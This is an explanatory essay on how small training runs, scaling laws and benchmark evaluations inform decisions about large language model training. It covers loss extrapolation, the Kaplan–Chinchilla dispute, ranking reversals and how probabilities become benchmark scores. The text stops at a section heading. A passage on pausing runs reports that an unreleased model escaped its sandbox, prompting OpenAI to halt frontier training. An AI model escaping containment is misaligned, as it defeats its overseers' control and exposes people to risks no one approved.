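# Whether capability evaluations in research settings can track the scaling trends that training decisions depend on

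## Training decisions and the evaluations meant to inform them

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, the core of the test is usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, with a rule for scoring the answers. The evaluation also includes the test conditions, the grading and how the results are reported. Developers evaluate finished models, but they also use evaluations to make decisions about models they have not yet trained. A full-scale training run costs too much to repeat, so developers choose its data, size or length by trying the options on small models first and extrapolating from the results.

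How well extrapolation works depends on what is being extrapolated. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) write in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that the scaling of a model's average error in predicting text is well established, but that the literature on specific abilities is much less conclusive. In a call for research proposals in early 2025, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy described capability evaluations as closer to snapshots of current performance than to guides to future development.

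### Basic terms

Language model training has two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then applies supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems, a scoring rule rewards good attempts, and the training algorithm makes such attempts more likely. The training recipe is the full set of choices that define a run, including the data mixture and the learning rate.

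Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. For pretraining, the usual approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of training tokens. Each parameter requires about two operations per token to compute the prediction and about four more to compute the correction. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. As Schaeffer and colleagues note, the formula omits part of the computation for attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, but this part is negligible when the model is wide enough relative to the length of its input.

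Loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative log probability that a model gives to the next token of held-out text (text outside its training data). Lower is better, and a loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means that the model gives the right token a geometric mean probability of one half. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, names held-out loss as the company's primary measure of progress in pretraining. It gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, so two quite different models can differ in loss by less than 0.1.

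A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss or a score to model size, data or training compute. A common form is L(C) = E + k/C^α, where E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and k and α set how high above the floor the curve starts and how fast it falls. To fit the formula, researchers train a scale ladder, a series of models with one recipe and increasing compute. The constants apply only to that recipe, so *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) restricts each family of experiments to a single recipe. Strictly speaking, a developer who changes the data has to fit a new curve. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), a study of RL, offers a usable standard by which a law is predictable if the trend is stable enough that measurements at small budgets approximate it well and extrapolate to larger ones.

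### What developers decide

Choosing training data means deciding which text to include, in what proportions, and how often to repeat the scarce parts. According to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), data teams at frontier AI companies routinely train small proxy models to make these decisions. The teams need to know which candidate mixture will give the best model at full size more than they need to know that model's exact score.

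Architecture, the layout of the network, poses a similar problem, with the added risk that a design may help small models but not large ones, or the reverse. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) provides an example of a careful check. It fitted scaling curves to runs from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, then tested them with a further run at eight times the largest compute in the fit. The results matched the predicted curves. The new design, a network that gains parameters during training, increased its lead over the standard one as compute grew, so a comparison at only the smallest scale would have understated its advantage.

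Developers also have to choose how to divide a fixed compute budget C between model size N and training tokens D, since a larger N means a smaller D. One aim is to find the split that gives the lowest loss. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) formalizes this as a joint search over settings that determine compute, such as model size, and settings that do not, such as the learning rate, which have to be right together at the target budget. Another aim is to make the model cheaper to run, which favors a smaller one. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* observes that AI companies consistently train smaller models on more data than the loss-minimizing split would suggest. Developers therefore also have to forecast inference compute, the compute that a model uses to answer. Sometimes the available hardware limits the choice. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models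 gone?* reports an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and attributes this partly to a shortage of chips and partly to more efficient ways of turning compute into performance.

The RL budget has become a major decision in its own right. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites a more than tenfold increase in RL compute between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) divides the planning into estimating the workload, predicting the returns from more compute, and allocating a limited budget. The developer must know how quickly performance improves with more RL and where it levels off, and must also decide how much compute to take from pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this division with chess-playing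 models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, because a sweep over both stages is too expensive for frontier language models. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. At least in chess, then, a developer who applied the best split for a small budget to a larger one would give RL too little compute.

Finally, a developer may have to decide whether to continue or pause a run. Many companies have safety frameworks that tie precautions to capability thresholds, and Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes assessments that check a model for prespecified capabilities and inform the decisions that follow. To decide on a pause, the developer needs to know whether the next stretch of training will carry the model over a threshold before that training begins. OpenAI faced such a decision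 in August 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it conducted smaller-scale training and evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The stated purpose of the smaller runs was to assess behaviour, validate safeguards and gather evidence of alignment, so they were meant to provide more than a capability forecast.

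### Predicting a level and predicting an order

These decisions call for two kinds of prediction. The first is what score the larger model will reach. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the accuracy that a given pretraining budget can attain after current post-training. Its estimate for 10²⁴ FLOP is about 0.54 on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The second is which of two recipes will be better at the target scale.

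*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measures prediction error and decision accuracy separately. Prediction error is the gap between the predicted and actual scores. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of recipes that the small-scale test ranks in the same order as the large-scale result, so random guessing gets 50%. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose two recipes will score 60.0 and 60.5 at full scale. Forecasts of 60.4 and 60.1 are each off by only 0.4 points, but they lead the developer to pick the wrong recipe. Forecasts of 50.0 and 50.5 are each ten points off, but they lead to the right choice.

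A developer choosing data or an architecture mostly needs to know how the options rank. Deciding whether to pause at a capability threshold, or whether to spend a large sum on a run at all, depends on the absolute level of capability. Choosing the model size and RL budget requires both kinds of information, because the developer compares options and also needs to know whether the best one is worth its price.

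A company that trains one large model on its chosen recipe can check the forecast for that model, but it can't check whether the forecast ranked the recipes correctly, because it never sees how the rejected recipe would have performed. Earlier researchers had the same gap, as Magnusson and colleagues point out, because they validated their methods with an impressive final model or with low prediction error on a few large ones. Magnusson and colleagues trained all 25 of their data recipes to completion at the target size so that they could compare them.

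### What a research setting lacks

Here, working in a research setting means evaluating small, partly trained or already released models under standard test conditions, outside the developer's full-scale pipeline. This includes the work of university groups and of company data teams that use proxy models.

Research settings most obviously lack large training runs. The DataDecide suite took about 820,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, yet its largest models have only 1 billion parameters and were each trained with about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Transformer puts the pretraining compute GPT-5 would have needed to follow its predecessors' pattern at 10²⁷ FLOP, more than a million times as much. Limited compute is also a problem for RL research. Developers would most like to know where the training curve flattens, but this typically happens only late in training, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026)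 places it far beyond the reach of most compute-limited runs.

Developers can also save checkpoints throughout training and test each one, while outsiders usually get only the finished model. Schaeffer and colleagues chose open model families with dense coverage of sizes and checkpoints, but none of these families goes beyond 13 billion parameters. For many released models, outsiders can only estimate the training compute, which introduces error into the horizontal axis of any scaling plot. Tests on small base models also miss the effects of the post-training that will shape the final product, and benchmark conditions differ from real use. Limited access is a further obstacle for independent evaluators, and Open Philanthropy expected it to get worse as security requirements tighten.

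Researchers working at small scale, however, can do three things that a developer with one enormous run cannot: train models with the rejected recipes, use many random seeds and run complete sweeps.

### The chain from a small run to a model in use

Basing a full-scale decision on a small test takes four steps of inference. The developer first extrapolates from small runs to the loss of the large base model, then predicts a benchmark score from that loss. Many trends become irregular at this second step. The third step is to estimate how post-training will change the score, and the fourth is to estimate how the post-trained model's score relates to its performance in use.

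An accurate forecast of loss is not enough to predict a model's capabilities. The OpenAI essay acknowledges that loss does not directly correspond to any task people care about, and that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, greatly increases capabilities without reducing loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi interpreted OpenAI's published losses as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If that interpretation is right, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, and even a perfect forecast of loss would not have predicted it.

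Errors also compound across the steps. If each of the four steps preserved the order of a pair of recipes 90% of the time, independently of the others, the final order would match the original only about 70% of the time, including cases where reversals cancel out. Real steps are surely not independent, so this figure is only an illustration.

### When the curves cross

A decision can go wrong at the first step even when every measurement is accurate. Suppose recipe A's loss is 2.0 + 1.2/x^0.10 and recipe B's is 2.0 + 1.5/x^0.15, where x is training compute in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP. B's loss starts higher but falls faster.

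| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss of A | Loss of B | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.20 | 3.50 | A, by 0.30 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.95 | 3.06 | A, by 0.11 |
| 8.7 × 10¹⁹ | 2.77 | 2.77 | the curves cross |
| 10²² (target) | 2.48 | 2.38 | B, by 0.10 |

A developer who tests at 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP finds that recipe A performs better at both scales and picks it, but A is the worse recipe at the target scale. Both measurements are correct, so repeating them with a hundred random seeds would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

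The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.11 as compute increases tenfold. A crude straight-line extrapolation of that trend against the logarithm of compute correctly puts B ahead at 10²², but it predicts a lead of 0.47 when the actual lead is 0.10.

Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, give the exact condition for a reversal: the gap must change between the two scales by more than the early leader's advantage at the small scale. Between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP, A improves by about 0.48 and B by about 0.69, so B gains 0.21 on A and overcomes A's initial lead of 0.11. More precise small runs would improve the estimate of that initial lead, but they would not determine how much the gap changes with scale.

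Their experiments include a real case. They mixed 100 million tokens of specialist text with general web text in a fixed proportion and varied the number of passes over the specialist text. On Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical text, sixteen passes gave a lower loss than eight in a model with 50 million parameters. At 80 million parameters, the loss was 0.104 higher with sixteen passes than with eight. At 520 million, it was 0.524 higher in one experiment and 0.509 higher in a second with fresh seeds, and eight passes did better in all twelve paired comparisons. Choosing sixteen passes based on the smallest model would also have doubled the number of training tokens, because in this design more passes mean a longer run. The case differs slightly from the table above because the recipes whose ranking reverses with model size use unequal compute, but the developer's mistake is the same.

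It is harder to say how common such crossings are. Khatri and colleagues found RL methods that looked better at small compute but were worse when extrapolated to large compute. Magnusson and colleagues found that the trends of their data recipes crossed frequently. Ranking the recipes at a single small size cannot be used to predict any crossing, but it still worked well enough to suggest that few of the crossings changed the outcome. They add that true crossings are hard to distinguish from noise in the evaluations.

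## Extrapolating training loss from small runs

### The loss formula

A scaling law in compute alone can't tell a developer how to divide that compute between model size and data. For this, researchers usually use a formula with a separate term for each:

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Here p is the number of parameters, d is the number of training tokens, and ε is the floor, or irreducible loss (N, D and E in the previous section). The floor exists because no model can predict text perfectly. The term ζ/p^ι is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and η/d^κ is the extra loss from limited data. The coefficients ζ and η set how large these two terms are, and the exponents ι and κ set how fast they shrink as p and d grow. Together the two terms make up the reducible loss.

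*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) popularized this formula. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. Their fitted constants, which *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) gives to four digits, were ε = 1.6934, ζ = 406.4, ι = 0.3392, η = 410.7 and κ = 0.2849. For Chinchilla, their largest model, with 70 billion parameters and about 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.09 + 0.14 = 1.92.

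Since training compute c is about 6pd, a developer with a fixed budget can only enlarge the model by cutting the data. The loss is lowest where moving a little compute in either direction gains nothing, which happens when ι·ζ/p^ι = κ·η/d^κ. Solving for p and d gives

p ∝ c^(κ/(ι+κ)), d ∝ c^(ι/(ι+κ)), and L − ε ∝ c^(−ικ/(ι+κ)).

If the two exponents are equal, model size and data should both grow as the square root of compute. The last expression is the one-variable law from the previous section. That law therefore describes models with the best split between size and data at every budget.

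### Fitting and checking it

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes the standard fitting procedure. A program searches for the five constants that minimize the gaps between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. It squares small gaps but counts larger ones only in proportion to their size, so that one bad run does not dominate the fit. Because the search can get stuck on a mediocre solution, the program starts it from a grid of 4,500 points and keeps the best result. To forecast a larger run, the developer puts the planned p and d into the formula.

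Backtests on past models often show small prediction errors. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a version of the power law to 221 of Hoffmann's runs with at most 4 billion parameters and predicted the loss of larger models with an average error of 1.34%. A more flexible curve reduced the error to 0.79%. *Predict before you train* (2026) extrapolated much further, to 113 times the largest compute in its fit, and its worst error on five new models was 0.66%. However, those models were trained on particle-physics data, so the result may not carry over to language.

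The law predicts less precisely when the pilot models are very small. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted the law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters, some of which saw the same data many times, and used it to predict the loss of models of 60 to 600 million. The typical error was about 8% of the loss, compared with about 5% on the fitted runs. That is small enough to follow the general trend but much too large to separate two similar recipes, whose losses can differ by less than 1% (0.025 at a loss of 2.5).

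The formula also needs its floor term, ε. On Pythia, a family of open models, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* found that a power law without ε predicted a loss 0.50 too low at 12 billion parameters. Adding the floor cut the formula's average error on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, from 22% to 6% for one version of the models and from 22% to 10% for the other.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

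The best-known failure of small-scale extrapolation concerned how to split compute between model size and data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, advised developers to train very large models on relatively little data. They found that optimal model size grew with compute, c, as c^0.73, while Hoffmann found c^0.50. Given 100 times as much compute, a developer following Kaplan's law would train a model about 29 times larger on 3.5 times as much data, while one following Hoffmann's would increase both tenfold.

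Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their own advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) traced the disagreement by reproducing Kaplan's method and correcting it one step at a time. The experiments used models with 5 to 901 million parameters and two text collections. The table gives the exponent of optimal model size after each correction.

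| Method | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten warmup for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match learning-rate decay to run length | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune optimizer settings by size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The reproduction starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had already adjusted their raw exponent of 0.88 for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. Leaving out a language model's last layer, which turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token, understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Kaplan's warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its full value, had a fixed length that was too long for small models, so they needed extra tokens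 to get past it. The fixed batch size was also too large for small models, leaving only a few hundred updates in an optimal run. Learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected, turned out to matter little.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors and make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate training curves for models of Kaplan's sizes, then analysed the curves without counting the embedding parameters. This gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the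 embeddings.

The two explanations differ in emphasis, but both involve mistakes that affect small models more than large ones. Such mistakes change the slope of the fitted line, so the forecast error grows as the line is extended to larger models. A mistake that changed every measurement by the same percentage would shift the line without changing its slope.

Hoffmann's constants are also less certain than they first appeared. *Chinchilla Scaling* refitted the formula to 240 data points from the study and got η = 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293, where the original value was 410.7. With all the new constants, the formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla instead of 1.92, with a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) estimated that the confidence interval for the model-size exponent is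 about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the reported width. The central estimate remained about 0.50, which still supports the advice to scale size and data together. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 scaling-law papers and found that they tend to omit details needed for reproduction, which often makes such checks difficult.

### Tuning the small models

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that scaling laws hold for very small models, and that researchers miss them because they tune too little. The team fitted the loss formula to models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million to make choices about the method, and saved models of 268 million for the final test. They trained every model on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

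At each size they tried random combinations of seven hyperparameters (settings fixed before training), including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They ran 826 to 934 combinations at each of the four small sizes, but only 64 at 268 million parameters. They then fitted the formula to the lowest loss at each size and token count.

To see how much tuning the law needs, they repeated the fit with fewer configurations per size. With 4 configurations no law was visible, and with 16 they still could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. With the full search, the typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.0045 bits per character, a unit of loss that does not depend on how a model divides text into tokens. The test models were eight times larger than the largest in the fit and used about 64 times the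 compute.

Small models need so much tuning because good configurations are rare. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random attempts therefore have about a 28% chance of finding at least one such configuration at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. The 0.1 margin is also generous, at more than twenty times the forecast error above.

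Lourie and colleagues also estimated that the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter near the optimum falls to about one as models grow. In their analysis, if γ hyperparameters matter and random noise is negligible, the expected gap between the best of M random runs and the true optimum shrinks as M^(−2/γ). Halving the gap takes four times as many runs when γ is 4, but about 1.4 times as many when γ is 1.

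Poor tuning can bias a forecast as well as make it noisier. When Porian and colleagues corrected the warmup, learning rate and batch size, the loss fell substantially at small scales and only slightly at larger ones. A developer who skips these corrections will measure losses that are too high for the smallest models. The loss then seems to fall faster with scale than it does, and the forecast for the large model is too optimistic.

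Other choices made the law more precise, but Lourie and colleagues could recognize it without them. Tuning separately for each token count halved the mean squared error on the test models, and adding learning-rate decay reduced it by 98%. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws, which seems to conflict with Pearce and Song. The results may be compatible, because Lourie and colleagues judged how well the formula predicts loss, while Pearce and Song studied the best split between model size and data. Loss changes little near the best split, so a formula can predict loss well and still get the split wrong.

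### How errors grow with distance

Even a well-tuned ladder of small runs gives only an estimate of the scaling exponent. Suppose a pilot model has a reducible loss of 1.00, which falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05. A thousandfold increase in compute would reduce it to 1,000^(−0.05) = 0.708. If the exponent is actually 0.045, the reducible loss would be 0.733. This error of 0.025 is more than twice as large as a 0.01 difference between two recipes at full scale. The developer would need about 2.2 times the planned compute to reach the predicted loss. To keep the error below 0.01, the developer would need to know the exponent to within about 0.002.

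An error in the exponent does not always put the recipes in the wrong order. If a flaw in the method makes both exponents too high by the same amount, the two forecasts move together and the better recipe probably still comes out ahead. Errors that differ between the recipes, such as random noise or tuning that suits one recipe better than the other, are more likely to reverse the order.

Lourie and colleagues show how an error in a single measurement carries through to the forecast. For a simple power law with a known floor, the forecast logarithm of the reducible loss is a weighted sum of the logarithms measured at the small sizes. With K equally spaced sizes, the weight on size number j is

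1/K + 12(j − m)(t − m)/(K(K² − 1)),

where m = (K + 1)/2 is the midpoint of the fitted sizes and t is the position of the target on the same scale. Take four sizes that double each time, as theirs do, and a target three doublings above the largest. The weights are then −1.10, −0.20, 0.70 and 1.60. If the reducible loss of the largest pilot model is 1% too high, the forecast will be about 1.6% too high. The same error in the smallest model makes the forecast about 1.1% too low, while an error in the second-smallest hardly matters. A developer should therefore measure the two ends of the ladder most carefully.

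In practice the floor, ε, must also be estimated, which adds further uncertainty, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to independent samples, each with 128 runs at each of the four small sizes. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart at larger scales because the estimates of ε varied widely. At large enough scales, the two penalty terms almost vanish, so comparing two forecasts amounts to comparing two floors. The small runs provide very little information about these floors because their losses have not yet begun to level off. Lourie and colleagues therefore warn against simply picking the model with the lowest extrapolated loss.

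Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how far forecasts can diverge when the fits are equally good. They took four published scale ladders, ran the standard fit, and searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the compute needed to reach a given loss was 14 to 146 times higher on the most pessimistic curve than on the most optimistic one. These are extremes, so a typical forecast error should be smaller. Some of the spread arose because the standard search missed the best fit, leaving a fitting error 2% to 180% above the minimum. But better optimization doesn't remove the problem, since two fits within 1% of the optimum on synthetic data still differed by a factor of about 75.

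Their remedy is to report the whole range of forecasts. Their algorithm divides the possible values of the constants into regions and calculates the lowest fitting error that each region could contain. It discards the regions that cannot contain a good fit and splits the others until it can bound the predictions of all the near-optimal fits. A developer can then see whether two recipes' ranges overlap at the target scale, though the bounds still assume that the formula holds at that scale.

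### A test on normalization layers

Lourie and colleagues used their method to study where to place normalization layers, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. These layers rescale the numbers passing through a network, which helps keep training stable. The original transformer, the basis for most language models, placed them after each block (post-norm). Later designs moved them before it (pre-norm).

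They trained both versions at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, with 128 configurations of each at the largest size and up to 512 at the smaller ones. When data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 at 4 million. The whole experiment used about as much compute as five runs at a billion parameters.

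Before comparing the curves, the researchers checked whether the search had come close to the best configurations, whether tuning got easier with scale, and whether models with equal loss also had similar task accuracy. They then fitted each scaling law on the two smaller model sizes and tested it on the largest. Post-norm was harder to tune than pre-norm and improved less with size over the sizes they tried.

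Beyond those sizes, the post-norm curve eventually overtook the pre-norm curve if each design had its own floor, ε, but pre-norm stayed ahead if the two shared one. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it led where the data were most reliable and was easier to tune. Pre-norm is also current practice, but they knew that before they started, so the case study is weaker evidence than correctly predicting the answer to an open question would be.

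### When equal loss means equal capability

Choosing an architecture by its loss makes sense only if a lower loss also brings better capabilities. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested this link with more than 6,000 checkpoints. They plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. They changed one part of the training recipe at a time to see whether the models stayed on the same curve.

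Changing the architecture, tokenizer, model size, context length or optimizer settings barely shifted the curve, but changing the pretraining data shifted it a lot. The table compares Llama and Mamba, two quite different architectures, at about 420 million parameters and 8 billion training tokens.

| Pretraining data | Model | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
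| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 (general web text) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 (general web text) | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on general text, but their losses on the test answers differ by 0.74. Replacing Llama with Mamba changes the test loss by at most 0.16. The match between architectures is only approximate, since on FineWeb-Edu the model with the slightly higher general loss does better on the tests. A lower loss on correct answers does not guarantee a higher score, as one Mamba model followed the curve on a set of science questions but its accuracy never rose above chance.

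The correspondence can also fail when the data stay the same. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with different strengths of weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero. The weakest of three settings gave the lowest pretraining loss (2.609, against 2.621 and 2.706), but both of the others performed noticeably better after fine-tuning. This does not contradict the results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who tried only two fairly weak settings and did not fine-tune their models. They also mention that gradually adding layers during training can change how loss translates into accuracy, so a developer considering a growing network like the one in the previous section would have to check its capabilities separately.

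Changing the training data breaks the correspondence between loss and task performance because loss is an average over many kinds of text. Suppose a validation set is half mathematics and half fiction. One model has a loss of 2.0 on the mathematics and 3.0 on the fiction, and another has the reverse. Both average 2.5, but the first will probably be better at mathematics. Models trained on the same data tend to improve on the different kinds of text in the same proportions, so the average is a good guide to each, but different data change those proportions. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports such differences in task performance at equal validation loss, and proposes giving more weight to the tokens that matter for a given capability.

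The choice of validation text can change which training data look better. In Mayilvahanan's results, a Llama model trained on a version of The Pile, a mixed text collection, has a lower loss than one trained on FineWeb-Edu (2.75 versus 3.89) when the validation text comes from The Pile, but a higher loss (3.32 versus 2.90) when it comes from FineWeb-Edu. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend their method for changes to the model with the data held fixed. They expect researchers to need other techniques for choosing data, because loss is then no longer a proxy for capability and benchmark scores are hard to extrapolate directly.

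## From training loss to benchmark scores

A developer can avoid choosing a validation text by measuring loss on the benchmark's correct answers. But a benchmark score usually counts right answers, and a model's loss on the correct answer can fall while the model still gets the question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues followed the calculation from loss to score on multiple-choice tests to find where the connection with training compute weakens. They used five families of open models and twelve benchmarks.

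### How a probability becomes a score

The calculation starts with the log probability that the model gives to the text of the right answer, which is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed. Exponentiating it gives an ordinary probability, p(right). Because the right answer competes with every other possible continuation, this number is often tiny. The next step compares it with the listed choices only:

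share of the right answer = p(right) / (p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D))

The model scores 1 on the question if the right answer has the largest share, and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the average score over all questions.

For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues correlated these quantities with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation for log probability was above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. Exponentiating the log probability made no difference, because they used a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. Dividing by the total probability of the listed choices reduced the proportion of questions above 0.75 to 40%, and converting the resulting shares to accuracy reduced the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

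The large drop comes from the wrong answers. As compute grows, the right and wrong answers both tend to gain probability, perhaps because a better model assigns less probability to text that could not be an answer. Suppose the probability of the right answer doubles from 0.001 to 0.002 while the combined probability of the wrong answers rises from 0.002 to 0.006. The right answer's share of the total then falls from one third to one quarter. A developer who knows only p(right) cannot predict this, since the probabilities of the wrong answers can differ by many orders of magnitude at the same p(right).

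Accuracy also depends on how much probability a model gives the most likely wrong answer. In the following example, a larger model gives the right answer more probability than a smaller model does but gets the question wrong.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the right answer | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Share of the strongest wrong answer | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Share of each other wrong answer | 0.225 | 0.125 |
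| Negative log of the right answer's share | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy on this question | 1 | 0 |

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the share of probability the model gives each answer choice and the ideal share, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest. It changes gradually, so it can make an apparent jump in performance look smooth, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that it did not restore the lost correlation with compute. The score still depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong answers.

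Averaging over many questions may not solve the problem. If one wrong answer gains 0.1 in probability and another loses 0.1, the effects on accuracy do not cancel unless both were equally close to overtaking the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong choice on each question, though they leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

Some of the final drop in correlation occurs because a model's answer to a single question is scored as either right or wrong. If eight models are ranked by compute and only the largest answers a question correctly, the rank correlation between compute and accuracy is 0.58, even though the trend is regular. This effect cannot explain the earlier drop from 90% to 40%, because the shares are continuous. Developers mostly forecast average accuracy over thousands of questions, which may be predictable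 even when the correlation on single questions is weak.

### Why scores seem to jump

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and it appears abruptly in larger ones. An all-or-nothing scoring rule can make an ability look emergent even when the model improves steadily. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, all of which must be right, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. Raising that chance from 80% to 95% raises the chance of a fully correct answer from about 11% to about 60%.

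| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Chance that the whole answer is right | Expected right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.107 | 10.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.349 | 34.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.599 | 59.9 |

The first model would score zero on a 100-question test about 91% of the time. If its accuracy per token rose to 0.6, its chance of giving a fully correct answer would be six times as high, but it would still usually get no more than one question right. The developer would see no progress and then a sudden rise. Recording the loss, or using a much larger test, would reveal the earlier improvement.

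The final score still matters even when a smoother measure is available. A program with one wrong token may not run, so a user may well need all ten tokens to be correct. The developer has to convert the forecast back into the final score, and has to choose the method before seeing the large model's results, because with hindsight it is easy to find a transformation that turns a past jump in scores into a smooth curve.

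Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered such forecasts for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate, the model's chance of solving a problem. The report plots the results for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI extrapolated across a factor of 1,000 in compute, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025).

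This was a real forecast, but it covered problems that several smaller models already solved often enough for OpenAI to estimate pass rates. A developer worried about a new capability would care more about the hardest problems. The average log pass rate also does not determine the score. Two problems with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.001 have the same average log pass rate as two with pass rates of 0.03, but the expected score is 45% for the first pair and 3% for the second. Grouping problems by difficulty reduces this ambiguity because pass rates within each group are more alike.

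### Jumps that survive a change of metric

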